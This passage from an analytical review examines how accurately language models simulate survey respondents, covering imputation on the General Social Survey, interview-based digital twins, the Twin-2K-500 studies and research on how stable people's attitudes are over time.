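| 4–5 | 0.858 | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| 6–7 | 0.869 | 0.862 | 0.819 |
| 8 or more | 0.835 | 0.838 | 0.855 |

Accuracy does not decline steadily with distance in time. At eight years or more, it was 0.020 lower for backcasting and 0.035 lower for interpolation than at one year, but slightly higher for forecasting. Even at the longest distances, the estimated population shares had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with the real shares.

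The survey interviews different people in each round, so this does not show that a simulation of a person stays accurate for eight years. The model is never tested on whether it can predict someone's change of mind. It predicts, for example, how a woman interviewed in 1990 would have answered a question from the 2006 survey if she had been asked it in 1990. The information about her is from the same year as the answer being predicted, and only the question comes from another time.

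Forecasting here is also easier than forecasting opinion in 2030, for which no survey answers exist yet. When the model forecasts answers to a question in 2018, it has already learned from the 2018 respondents' answers to other questions. If the country has become more liberal since the question last appeared, those answers will reflect it.

Another result fits this explanation. When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers representing the years, so that the model used the wrong year's numbers to make predictions, the AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.849. Each respondent belongs to a single year, so the numbers representing the respondent can contain most of the information the model needs about the period.

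Most opinions change slowly enough that much simpler methods also work. Kim and Lee fitted a trend line to each question's past averages and extended it to the missing year. Across all questions, the best trend line missed the real share by about 3 points on average, and the model by 3.8. The model was slightly better when the nearest answers were at least three years away, with an error of 4.7 points against about 5.

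The model has a clearer advantage when only one other year is available, because a trend line needs at least two. On these questions, the model's average error was 5.1 points, compared with 21.5 for matrix factorization. Kim and Lee did not report the error from assuming that the share had stayed the same, which would be a natural comparison.

### Removing related questions and checking against other polls

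The survey often includes several questions on one subject, so the model might predict the missing answer to a question from the answer to a nearly identical one. In one test of this on the missing-years task, Kim and Lee removed entire modules of related questions instead of single questions. The predicted share was within five percentage points of the real one in 72.8% of cases, almost the same as the 73.6% in the main test.

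In the second test, the target was the question of whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and they removed the questions whose answers correlated most strongly with it. The strongest correlation was 0.645, for the question on whether homosexual sex is wrong. Removing the top 50 questions lowered the AUC only slightly. This suggests that the model can use a broad pattern of beliefs and does not depend on a few close substitutes. However, the test covers only one question, and its subject is closely tied to religion, abortion and sexual morality, on which the survey has many questions. The model also still had answers to the target question from other years.

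To check their predictions for years when the General Social Survey did not ask a question, Kim and Lee looked for the same question in the Roper Center's archive of American polls, which goes back to 1935. They used embeddings to find similar questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, to check the matches. Where both sources had real answers for the same question and year, their averages had a rank correlation of 0.82. Kim and Lee's predictions for the survey's missing years had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the Roper polls, which is nearly as high.

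This check is loose, though. The two sets of real polls differed by 11.2 points on average, and the model differed from the Roper polls by 12.0. Kim and Lee attribute the gap between the polls to differences in sampling and survey design. Some of it may also come from the matching, because Gemini was told to judge whether agreeing with one question would generally imply agreeing with the other, which can be true of questions with different wording and different levels of support. A model can also raise its rank correlation across many questions by knowing which statements are popular, which it could learn from other years.

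Individual trends are more informative, because the model has to get the change right. The survey asked about same-sex marriage between 2006 and 2018, and the model's estimates for earlier years followed the rise in support that Roper polls recorded from 1992. After 1996, the survey stopped asking about busing Black and white children to schools in other districts. Gallup asked a similar question in 2019, and the model's estimate for that year was close to Gallup's result. Kim and Lee chose the four such trends they showed to represent different patterns of missing years, so these examples illustrate what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

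### Why unasked questions are harder

When people have answered the target question in other years, the model can learn from their answers how popular the statement is and which kinds of people agree with it. For an unasked question, it has to infer both from the wording. The choice of language model therefore made little difference for skipped answers and missing years, but a large difference for unasked questions. RoBERTa-large, GPT-J-6B and Alpaca-7B all scored between 0.860 and 0.868 on skipped answers, but scored 0.573, 0.661 and 0.701 respectively on unasked questions.

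The model did slightly worse on unasked questions with the right respondent's numbers (AUC 0.701) than on missing years with the wrong respondent's numbers (0.720). By this measure, having other people's answers to the question helped at least as much as knowing who was answering. Both figures include credit for knowing which statements are popular, so they don't show how well the model ranks people on any one unasked question.

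Because the model relies on a question's wording, its predictions are also sensitive to small changes in that wording. Kim and Lee compared its predictions for two versions of the question on same-sex marriage. The predicted share in favour was 37.4% for the wording "have the right to marry" and 27.9% for "should have the right to marry". The survey never included both versions in the same year, so nobody knows whether real answers would have differed by as much.

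Some questions on the missing-years task scored below 0.5, which means the model tended to rank people in the wrong order. "I consider myself pro-choice" scored 0.797, but "I consider myself pro-life" scored 0.388. Embeddings often place opposites close together, so the model may have treated the second statement as a version of the first. Approval of the president's performance scored 0.443, probably because the question refers to different presidents over time, and Republicans and Democrats swap sides when the presidency changes hands.

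The drop to 0.701 does not show how well a stronger model would do. Alpaca is small and old, and its representation of each question is reduced to 50 numbers by a layer trained on only about 3,300 questions. The model also can't read a respondent's earlier answers and reason from them, because it has only 50 numbers that summarise them. In an appendix experiment, fine-tuning Alpaca's own weights changed the AUC on unasked questions by less than 0.01. However, the original model scored 0.671 in that experiment instead of 0.701, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

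In another respect, the test was too easy, because Kim and Lee removed a random tenth of the questions, which often left similar ones in the training data. For example, the survey has two nearly identical questions on same-sex marriage, with an embedding similarity of 0.99. Kim and Lee warn that their results cover only questions related to others in the survey, and that they can't tell from their data how the model would do on a new subject such as attitudes to K-pop.

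### Prompted and newer models

Kim and Lee also compared their model with two much larger ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 2018 survey. They gave the larger models each person's demographics, alone or with the person's answers to ten other questions, and asked them to predict the person's answer to the target question. On the same survey, Kim and Lee's model predicted answers to unasked questions with 67.2% accuracy.

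| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 63.8% | 65.5% |
| Plus ten random answers | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Plus the ten answers most correlated with the target | 70.3% | 70.1% |

Kim and Lee conclude that the two approaches did about equally well on unasked questions. They base this on the last row, where choosing the ten answers required other people's answers to the target question. Those answers wouldn't exist for a truly unasked question. The first two rows are the fairer comparison, and in them the much smaller trained model did slightly better.

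The last row is still useful. Ten random answers added less than one percentage point to either model's accuracy, while the ten most correlated added five or six. When nobody has answered the target question, choosing relevant answers by judgement or similar wording might recover some of that gain.

Newer models have not clearly become better at simulating survey respondents. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about their work. The researchers gave each model eleven facts about each of 100 respondents, such as age, job and employer size, and had it answer the whole questionnaire. They then scored how closely each simulated sample resembled the real one. In five of ten product lines, the newest release did worse than an earlier one by more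 than chance would explain, and it did not do better by that margin in any line.

That score describes the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether the models predicted each person's answers correctly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested individual predictions with a different set of models, 14 "decision models" that return a probability for each point of the answer scale. All 14 predicted people's answers less well than the frequencies of other respondents' answers did. A regression trained on the same eleven facts and on other people's answers improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. The facts contained very little information about how each person would answer, so a better model could not have used them to predict much more accurately.

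*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four prompted models on the General Social Survey. The best, a version of Claude Sonnet, only tied with a simple lookup based on demographic groups, which was right 58.9% of the time. A logistic regression reached 62.2%. As in the Lithuanian study, the baselines had learned from other people's answers to the same questions, and the models' shortfall again shows the value of those answers.

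Richer information about the person helps more, as Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations showed on the same survey. Their prompts contained no one's answers to the target questions, so among prompted simulations they come closest to Kim and Lee's third task. But those questions and their results have been public for years and may be in the model's training text. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl avoided that problem by using an unpublished survey, on which the newer models did little or no better than simple comparisons of wording.

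When a question is new to everyone, such as those that researchers wrote for a Baltimore survey in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model has to predict both how the population will answer and how each person will. Ku and colleagues told their models how the population answers, but even the best model only modestly beat guessing the most common answer, so much of each person's answer remained unexplained.

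## Moving to new subjects and new kinds of behaviour

In the summer of 2024, each of Park and colleagues' 1,052 participants talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. They then answered the General Social Survey, played five economic games for money, filled in a personality inventory and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The team could therefore use one model to simulate the same people and compare how well it predicted their opinions, traits and behaviour. After designing the study and collecting the data, three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

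### Attitudes

On the 150 survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, the person's other survey answers were as useful as the interview. Each alone gave an accuracy of about 69% (69.3% and 69.4%) and an individual gain of 47%, while the two together gave a gain of 65%. Participants had also written a short paragraph about their background and personality. With only that paragraph, the model's accuracy was 59.7%, slightly lower than the 60.4% it reached with demographic facts.

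The study has used the same participant data since 2024 but has changed models. The first version used GPT-4o. An abstract of a later version, posted under the title *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reports accuracy, as a share of test-retest agreement, of 74% from demographic facts, 83% from interviews, 82% from surveys and 86% from interviews and surveys combined. The equivalent figures for the November 2026 version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, work out at 76%, 87%, 87% and 92%. The individual gain from the combined data rose from about 46% to 65%, while the score from demographic facts hardly changed. The improvement seems to come from the newer model making better use of long transcripts rather than guessing better from short profiles. The team also revised its analysis between versions, which may account for some of the change.

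Peng and colleagues argued that nobody could judge the early results without knowing how closely the interview questions resembled the survey questions. If a man tells the interviewer that he has been on disability benefits for 17 years, the model hardly needs to simulate him to answer a question about whether he has a supervisor at work.

In the 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and judged whether each person had stated their answer to each survey question, implied it or done neither. Participants had stated 10.5% of their answers and stated or implied 41.4%. The combined share was 70% for questions about facts and behaviour, 26% for political attitudes and votes, and 24% for social and moral attitudes.

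Interviews helped most where they covered the subject. Across the 150 questions, the interviews' advantage over survey answers correlated 0.51 with the share of people who had stated the answer in their interview. When people had neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, the interview simulations were still 5 points more accurate than the demographics-only baseline. Their lead over all questions was 9 points, so if the 200 participants are typical, their lead on the covered answers was about 15 points. By this rough arithmetic, the benefit of the interview is about two thirds smaller for answers it didn't cover.

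In a related test in the 2024 version, the team gave some simulations a person's survey answers but removed every answer in the same category as the question being predicted, using the survey designers' categories. These simulations did worse than the ones that worked from interviews. In the 2026 version, the team removed only the answers to the questions being predicted, and the survey simulations did almost exactly as well as the interview ones. The two versions used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the results are what one would expect if much of the value of survey answers comes from neighbouring questions on the same subject.

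### Personality traits

The next task was to predict scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Participants rated themselves on 44 statements, and their ratings combine into a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. To predict one trait, the survey simulations received the person's ratings on the other four.

Within a person, the predicted scores correlated 0.73 with the real ones when the model had only demographic facts, 0.83 when it had the interview and 0.86 when it had all the data. People's own scores, measured two weeks apart, correlated 0.95. A model can get much of the 0.73 from the typical profile, in which agreeableness is higher than neuroticism. With only demographic facts, the average absolute error was 0.65 on the five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everybody.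 Using all the data cut the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for people's own retest.

Simulations based on interviews and those based on survey answers recovered the pattern of a person's traits about equally well. The interview simulations had larger errors (0.57 against 0.49) because they misjudged the overall level of people's traits and exaggerated the spread between high and low ones.

Here too, the result depended on what the interviews contained. People rarely rated themselves outright (2.6% of ratings), but they implied their rating for about half of the statements. Coverage was highest for neuroticism, at 84%, and lowest for openness, at 29%. On openness, the interview simulations had an error of 0.510, hardly better than the 0.526 for simulations based on the short self-written paragraph.

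Predicting a trait from a person's opinions and life history is a change of subject, but the input and the target are both things people say about themselves. In the economic games, the target is how people behave.

### Choices with real money

The participants played four well-known games and could earn up to $10 depending on their choices. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In the trust game, which participants played in both roles, the first player sends money to the second, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. In the public goods game, a player gets back fifty cents for each dollar they contribute to a common pot. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Park and colleagues converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1.

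None of the personal data improved on demographic facts.

| Target | Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | Two-week retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | Exact matches | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 65% |
| Personality traits | Average error, scale from 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Paid games | Average error, scale from 0 to 1 | 0.274 | 0.287 | 0.21 | about −20% |

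The small difference between the errors in the last row could be due to chance, so the gain is best read as zero. Predicting the sample average for everyone gives an error of 0.28. Within-person correlations were, if anything, worse with rich data, at 0.45 with the interview and survey compared with 0.56 with demographic facts alone.

Simulations built on richer data can predict a group's behaviour better without predicting individuals better, as happened in the prisoner's dilemma. Among the real participants, 64% cooperated. With demographic facts alone, 98% of the simulated players cooperated, and the error in predicting individuals was 0.369. With interviews, 75% cooperated, but the error rose to 0.398.

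People in this game either cooperate or defect, so the error is the share of people the simulation gets wrong. Of the real participants, 64% cooperated and 36% defected. A simulation that predicts cooperation for 75% of people, chosen at random, will be wrong about 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.43 of them. One that predicts cooperation for everyone will be wrong only about the 36% who defected. The interview simulations did a little better than 0.43, so the transcripts carried some information about who would defect, but not enough to make up for the errors added by varying the predictions.

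Park and colleagues describe the remaining problem as hyper-rationality, meaning that simulated people lean further than real ones towards the choice that earns them the most. This description fits only some of the results. Their index averages errors across five roles and counts only errors in the profitable direction. With the combined data it was 0.043, of which 0.036 came from the public goods game, where participants contributed 74% of their money and the simulations 56%. In the trust game, sending everything was the most profitable choice, because second players returned 47% of the tripled amount, but the simulations sent less than the participants did (52% against 68%).

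A simpler explanation for both games is that the model sends half and contributes half when it has no information about the person, and giving it a two-hour interview barely changes this.

Missing information could also explain the failure. No participant told the interviewer how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned models on other participants' choices, and the results fit this explanation. The error was 0.24 for the model given interviews and surveys and 0.25 for the model given demographic facts, and both models gave nearly everyone the same answer.

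A constant answer can beat the sample average on this measure. If four people give half and one gives nothing, predicting the average of 0.4 for everyone gives an error of 0.16, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.10. So even the models that had learned from other people's play gained mostly by finding the typical choice. The gap between a good constant answer and people's own consistency (0.21) is therefore narrow, and these games leave little room for any simulation to show that it can predict individual differences.

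Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money and reputation are at stake. They propose adding a measure of social value orientation, which asks people to divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others, or records of actual behaviour, such as everyday computer use. The social value measure relies on stated choices, which are subject to hypothetical bias, whereas behavioural records would be closer in kind to the behaviour being predicted.

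### Five published experiments

The participants also took part in five experiments that other researchers had published between 2015 and 2017, which tested, for example, whether people judge a harm as worse when they think it was intended and whether power makes people less trusting. Here the simulations had to predict the treatment effect, the difference in responses between groups that saw different versions of the same material.

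The simulated effects ranked the five studies much as the real effects did, with a correlation of 0.92 when the model had interviews and surveys. But they were far too large, typically 4.9 times the real effect with interviews and surveys and 8.2 times with demographic facts. This is partly because simulated people in the same group answered too much alike, which makes any difference between groups look bigger. In the study of power and trust, all 513 people simulated from demographic facts in one condition chose the same option, while only one of the 539 in the other condition did.

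One study tested whether dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them, and its participants showed no reliable effect. Simulations based on an interview also showed none, but those based only on demographic facts, a self-written paragraph or survey answers showed effects that the participants had not.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that five studies are too few to support broad conclusions about others. The original papers had also been public for years, so a model may have learned their results in training. A treatment effect describes groups, so a simulation can reproduce it while misjudging most of the individuals.

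### Fine-tuning on other people's answers

The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate model in the study, at 75.2%. Park and colleagues split their participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with a model trained on the interviews, surveys and target answers of the other four.

This figure is weak evidence of how well the model would predict distant targets, because the model had seen about 840 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. No such answers exist for a question nobody has been asked.

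When the extra training used demographic facts in place of interviews and surveys, the model reached only 62.2%, so it needed rich data to benefit from other people's answers. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that combines many small yes-or-no rules, reached 72.6% from survey answers and demographic facts after training on other people's answers to the same target questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.8% without seeing any of those answers. Using its general knowledge of how attitudes go together, it therefore did about as well on these questions as a purpose-built model with hundreds of training examples. That is impressive, though these are among the most studied survey questions in the world.

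Park and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training set. Peng and colleagues came close to testing this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their own panel's earlier answers and then gave it new studies. The fine-tuned model did worse than the best prompted version of GPT-4.1, whose predictions correlated 0.232 with people's answers. Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict human behaviour in general, also did worse than the GPT models. Peng and colleagues note that Centaur's weaker base model or their own formatting could explain its result.

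### Five hundred answers and nineteen new studies

Park and colleagues used old questions, and the subjects of many of them came up in the interview. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) offer a harder test in *Twin-2K-500*. They surveyed more than 2,000 Americans in four waves, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. Of the 500 questions, 279 were on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences, 48 from experiments on biases in judgement, 40 on prices and 14 on demographic facts.

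With a person's other answers in the prompt, the twins were about 72% accurate on questions the team had held back, which is 88% of people's own test-retest agreement. The twins also reproduced about half of the experimental effects in the human data. The team did not compare them with twins that had only demographic facts, so it is unclear how much the other 486 answers contributed.

Peng and colleagues made that comparison by inviting the same panel back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025. In total, 1,784 people took part in at least one. A group of 23 researchers designed the studies around their own interests, including privacy, luxury goods, hiring by algorithm, misinformation, creativity and political donations. Some studies used well-known experiments, some came from unpublished research and some were new. The researchers registered 164 outcomes before collecting the data,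 so they could not pick out the favourable ones afterwards. Each twin then answered the same questions as the person it simulated.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full data did not reliably improve accuracy over demographic facts. Peng and colleagues did not score the twins against a retest of the new questions. On the panel's original questions, people scored 0.817 against their own earlier answers. If that score is used as a stand-in for the missing retest, the individual gain would be (0.748 − 0.746) / (0.817 − 0.746), or about 3%.

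The correlations are more favourable to the twins. They were positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and clearly higher for twins given the full data than for those given demographic facts. The model without personal data scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version. But a correlation of 0.197 is low, and noise in people's answers can't explain it. If the new questions were about as reliable as the panel's old ones, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of nearly 0.8.

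The twins were also poor at estimating the group's average answer. They missed it by 0.352 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten randomly chosen people would be about as accurate.

Peng and colleagues tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none of the variations did more than modestly well. Their most useful check tested whether the models or the data were at fault. They took the 106 outcomes with answers from more than 650 people and trained XGBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, to predict each outcome from the same 500 answers. XGBoost had a large advantage because it learned from real people's answers to the target question.

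XGBoost's average correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The twins, which had seen nobody's answers to these questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. When both methods had only demographic facts, the twins matched XGBoost trained on about 225 people. On accuracy, the twins did only as well as XGBoost trained on about 75 people.

This result separates two reasons for failure. The first is that the 500 answers contain rather little about how someone will respond to a question on, say, online advertising, and no method can extract information that isn't there. That fits the levelling-off that occurs when many known answers correlate weakly with the target. The second is that the model had too few examples to learn from. With 500 inputs and only 650 people, a statistical model has trouble telling real patterns from chance ones, and it would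 probably do better with several thousand people. The limit of 0.29 therefore applies to XGBoost with 650 examples, not to the data itself.

Commercial twin methods have not clearly done better. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report on four experiments that copied approaches popular in industry, and they answer the title's question with "Not in any way we've tried". Verasight, the survey company that published the report, stands to benefit from that answer.

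### Results by subject

In a regression that allowed for differences between studies, Peng and colleagues found higher correlations for questions about cognitive skills, people's dealings with technology, and social matters such as conflict, helping others and personality. Correlations were lower for political questions, questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and questions that asked people to judge something as good or bad.

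This is partly because some subjects are further than others from the data the twins were given. More than half of the 500 questions are about personality and another 85 measure cognitive ability, but the twins had little on politics beyond party and ideology. Technology doesn't fit the pattern, because the twins did relatively well on it even though none of the six groups of questions is about it.

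Politics is also the subject on which the two projects differ most. Park and colleagues' simulations gained a good deal on the General Social Survey, which has many political questions, and the survey simulations did best in its attitude sections. The survey simulations had the person's answers to other political questions, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins mostly did not. Peng and colleagues do not explain the low political correlations, but note that they are consistent with earlier research on the opinions and political bias of language models. Any such bias would make the twins even less accurate, because a model with little evidence about a person's politics will fall back on its prior.

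### Five distortions

In the later version of their paper, Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five kinds. The first is insufficient individuation, where the twins vary too little and stay too close to the model prior. The second is stereotyping. On average, the full twins' answers differed from those of demographics-only twins by 0.132 of the answer scale, and from the real people's answers by 0.252. The 486 additional answers moved the twins only slightly away from what the model would predict for, say, a middle-aged Republican woman with a degree.

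The third is representation bias, or uneven accuracy across groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The fourth, which Peng and colleagues call ideological bias, is about the direction of the errors. Compared with the people they simulated, twins rated others as fairer and more trustworthy, hiring by algorithm as more acceptable and targeted advertising as less intrusive. Averaging the twins' answers would therefore make the public look friendlier to technology than it is.

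The fifth is hyper-rationality. Twins answered factual questions almost perfectly when the people they were modelled on did not, and they failed to show some well-known irregularities in how people choose between products. People also tend to stick with whatever option is already selected for them. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment that was almost certainly described in the model's training data. In a new experiment that Peng and colleagues designed, real people showed the effect and the twins did not. The twins seem to have reproduced the literature on the effect rather than the underlying tendency.

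Park and colleagues looked for the same five distortions and found that rich data reduced all of them except hyper-rationality in the paid games. Simulations with interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographics-only simulation. Simulations that had only the self-written paragraph agreed with the demographics-only simulation 15.6 points more often than with the real person. With rich data, errors also varied less between education and income groups than they did with only demographic facts, and about as much as people's own consistency varied.

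### What changes along with distance

The gain was 65% on attitudes, 51% on traits, about 3% on new studies and zero on paid games. These results differ in several ways besides how new the subject or behaviour is, so they can't be read as points on one curve.

Scores on different subjects are hard to compare, partly because the measures differ. Park and colleagues count exact matches on attitudes but use average error on traits and games, so a 50% gain on one does not mean the same as a 50% gain on the other. In the Twin-2K-500 results, the twins' accuracy was about 0.72 on held-back questions from the original surveys and 0.748 on the new studies. The new questions were more likely easier to score well on, since random answers already reached 0.629, than the twins were better at predicting answers on more distant subjects.

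Participants' retest reliability also differs between attitudes, traits and games. The gap between a simple baseline's score and the retest score is wide for attitudes and narrow for games. Where the gap is narrow, a small error in either score can make a modest gain look like a loss.

The two projects also differ in almost every other way, including the model (Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-4.1), the kind of personal data (a life story and opinions, or personality and reasoning tests), and how much the model had read about the questions. Any of these could explain the difference in results. I think most of it comes from the personal data, because Peng and colleagues found that changing the model mattered little in their studies, and XGBoost's low score suggests that their panel's answers were only weakly related to the new questions. But neither team tested this by running the other's data through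 its own procedure.

A cleaner experiment would keep the people, target questions, model and measure the same and change only which of a person's answers go into the prompt. It would start with answers to questions similar to the target and remove them step by step. Park and colleagues (2024) took one such step by dropping all answers in the target's category, but only for survey simulations. To run the experiment on paid choices, the prompts would first have to include similar decisions, such as the person's earlier choices with real money, and Park and colleagues' prompts contained none.

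## Predicting the same person at a later date

Most of the simulations so far were tested on answers that people gave within weeks of supplying the conditioning data. A digital twin built today and consulted in 2036 can also go wrong in three ways because time has passed.

A prediction may fail at a later date because the person has changed. A woman who opposes assisted dying at 30 may support it at 40, after watching her father die. The question may also refer to someone or something new, as questions about "the president" do when a new one takes office, so a man can reverse his answer without changing his politics. Events may also occur after the model's training cutoff. A model whose training text ends in 2019 has no information about COVID-19 or the division of Americans' views on face masks along party lines.

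A researcher can tell the model who is president or add recent news to the prompt, but needs new data from the person to learn that she has changed her mind. Asking her in advance how much she will change is a poor substitute, because people tend to underestimate it.

### Separating noise from change

People sometimes give different answers in two interviews even though their opinions have stayed the same. They may misread the question, hesitate between two options or be in a bad mood. Two interviews aren't enough to separate this noise from real change. If answers two years apart correlate 0.60, the differences could come entirely from poor measurement or entirely from changed opinions.

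The sociologist David Heise proposed a solution in 1969 that uses three interviews. Noise weakens the correlation between any two interviews by the same amount, however far apart they are, while real change accumulates. Let *ρ* be the question's reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Let *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ be the correlations between people's true attitudes at neighbouring interviews. The correlations between their answers are then

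*r*₁₂ = *ρs*₁₂, *r*₂₃ = *ρs*₂₃, *r*₁₃ = *ρs*₁₂*s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the reliability:

*ρ* = *r*₁₂*r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

Suppose answers correlate 0.60 between neighbouring interviews and 0.54 between the first and third. The reliability is then 0.60² / 0.54 = 0.67. The true attitudes correlate 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90 from one interview to the next, so most of the apparent instability was noise.

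The method assumes that a question is equally reliable each time it is asked, and that a person's next attitude depends on the current one and not separately on earlier ones. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied it to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed some respondents three times, about two years apart. Reliability was above 0.85 for 80 questions and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 84. A later analysis of more panels, *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, found lower reliability, with 133 of 293 questions above 0.70. Questions about demographic and religious facts were generally more reliable than questions about opinions.

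Heise's noise includes real changes of opinion that fade before the next interview. If a man is interviewed just after a scandal turns him against the banks for a month, he will give the same answers two weeks later, but two years later he will have returned to his usual view. The two-week test-retest agreement that Park and colleagues used may therefore be too high a standard for predictions several years ahead.

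### How settled adult opinions are

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no consistent opinions on policy and come up with an answer when an interviewer asks. If that is true of a person's answer to a question, a simulation has nothing stable to predict, however detailed its data about that person.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of how people's answers vary over time. In the "active updating" account, a change of mind lasts and becomes the starting point for the next answer. In the "settled dispositions" account, each person has a fixed baseline, and departures from it are temporary. The accounts differ in which earlier answer best predicts a third one. If changes last, the second answer should be a better guide than the first. If they fade, both should be equally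 informative. For 183 General Social Survey questions, asked between 2006 and 2014, Kiley and Vaisey fitted

predicted third answer = *α* + *β*[*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

The weight on the more recent answer, *φ*, is 0.5 when people only fluctuate around a baseline and approaches 1 when changes persist and noise is low. The other number, *β*, is near 0 when people answer at random and near 1 when earlier answers predict the third one well.

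For most questions, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of the 183 there was no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 (129) would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. These 18 extra people, under 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change on this question, even though its *φ* was higher than that of three quarters of the others.

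People's answers were inconsistent on some subjects, such as how much the government should spend on particular programmes, which supports Converse's argument. But their answers were consistent on abortion and legalising marijuana, which suggests that people have more real opinions than his argument implies.

In Vaisey and Kiley (2021), *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, the same pair used a different statistical method to analyse each question separately in each of the survey's three panels. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases, and a model of active updating fitted better in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. The results favoured updating in every panel for only three questions, which covered reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. A gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so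 the gun result suggests that the method can detect lasting change.

All six questions about gay rights, however, showed some lasting change, in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. The amount of lasting change differed between younger and older people on 22 questions, and younger people changed more on most of them. On some subjects, such as general political views, no lasting change was detectable after age 30. An interview with a 22-year-old may therefore go out of date sooner than one with a 50-year-old, at least on those subjects.

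These panels last only four years, and their results conflict with other evidence that people change after events such as major life transitions. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, examined this conflict using six long-running panels. Lersch found strong support for lasting change throughout life, though the change was small compared with the stable differences between people. Attitudes also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

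### What slow change does to a simulation

Attitude change that is too small to notice over four years can matter over ten. Suppose, for illustration, that true attitudes correlate 0.98 from one year to the next, and that each year's change is unrelated to earlier ones. Over ten years, the correlation falls to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A simulation that correlates 0.5 with a person's attitude today should then correlate about 0.41 (0.5 × 0.82) with their attitude in ten years. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of change.

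| Years ahead | Yearly correlation 0.995 | Yearly correlation 0.98 | Yearly correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

These figures are correlations with the person's true attitude. Correlations with a survey answer are lower because the answer contains noise. If the answer has a reliability of 0.7, the ten-year figure falls from 0.41 to 0.34.

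Multiplying the correlations is valid only if the simulation has no information about how the person will change beyond what their current attitude reveals. A model that correctly predicted that parenthood would change someone's views could do better than this product. Correlation also does not capture changes that everyone shares, such as a whole country becoming more favourable to same-sex marriage.

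The steady decline comes from the assumption about how people change. *Stability coefficients in longitudinal studies* (1993) reports that researchers on personality and intelligence have used this kind of exponential formula, which is equivalent to a version of Heise's model with constant reliability. If people's dispositions were settled instead, answers ten years apart would correlate as strongly as answers two years apart, and a simulation that had captured a person's baseline would lose no accuracy over time.

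Kiley and Vaisey's findings seem to favour the second view, but they are also compatible with the 0.98 in the example. With that value and a reliability of 0.7, answers two years apart would correlate at 0.67 and answers four years apart at 0.65. Fitting Kiley and Vaisey's formula to those correlations gives a *φ* of about 0.55, in the middle of the range where most of their questions fall. Four years is too short to distinguish this slow drift from no drift. Over ten years, the simulation's correlation would be 0.41 with slow drift and 0.50 with none, and Lersch's results from longer panels suggest that the figure for many attitudes lies between the two.

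### Questions that come to refer to something else

The question with the highest *φ* in Kiley and Vaisey's study was about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the US government. George W. Bush left office in January 2009, and the effect of his departure depended on when it fell within each panel.

| Panel | Presidents in office at the three interviews | *φ* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
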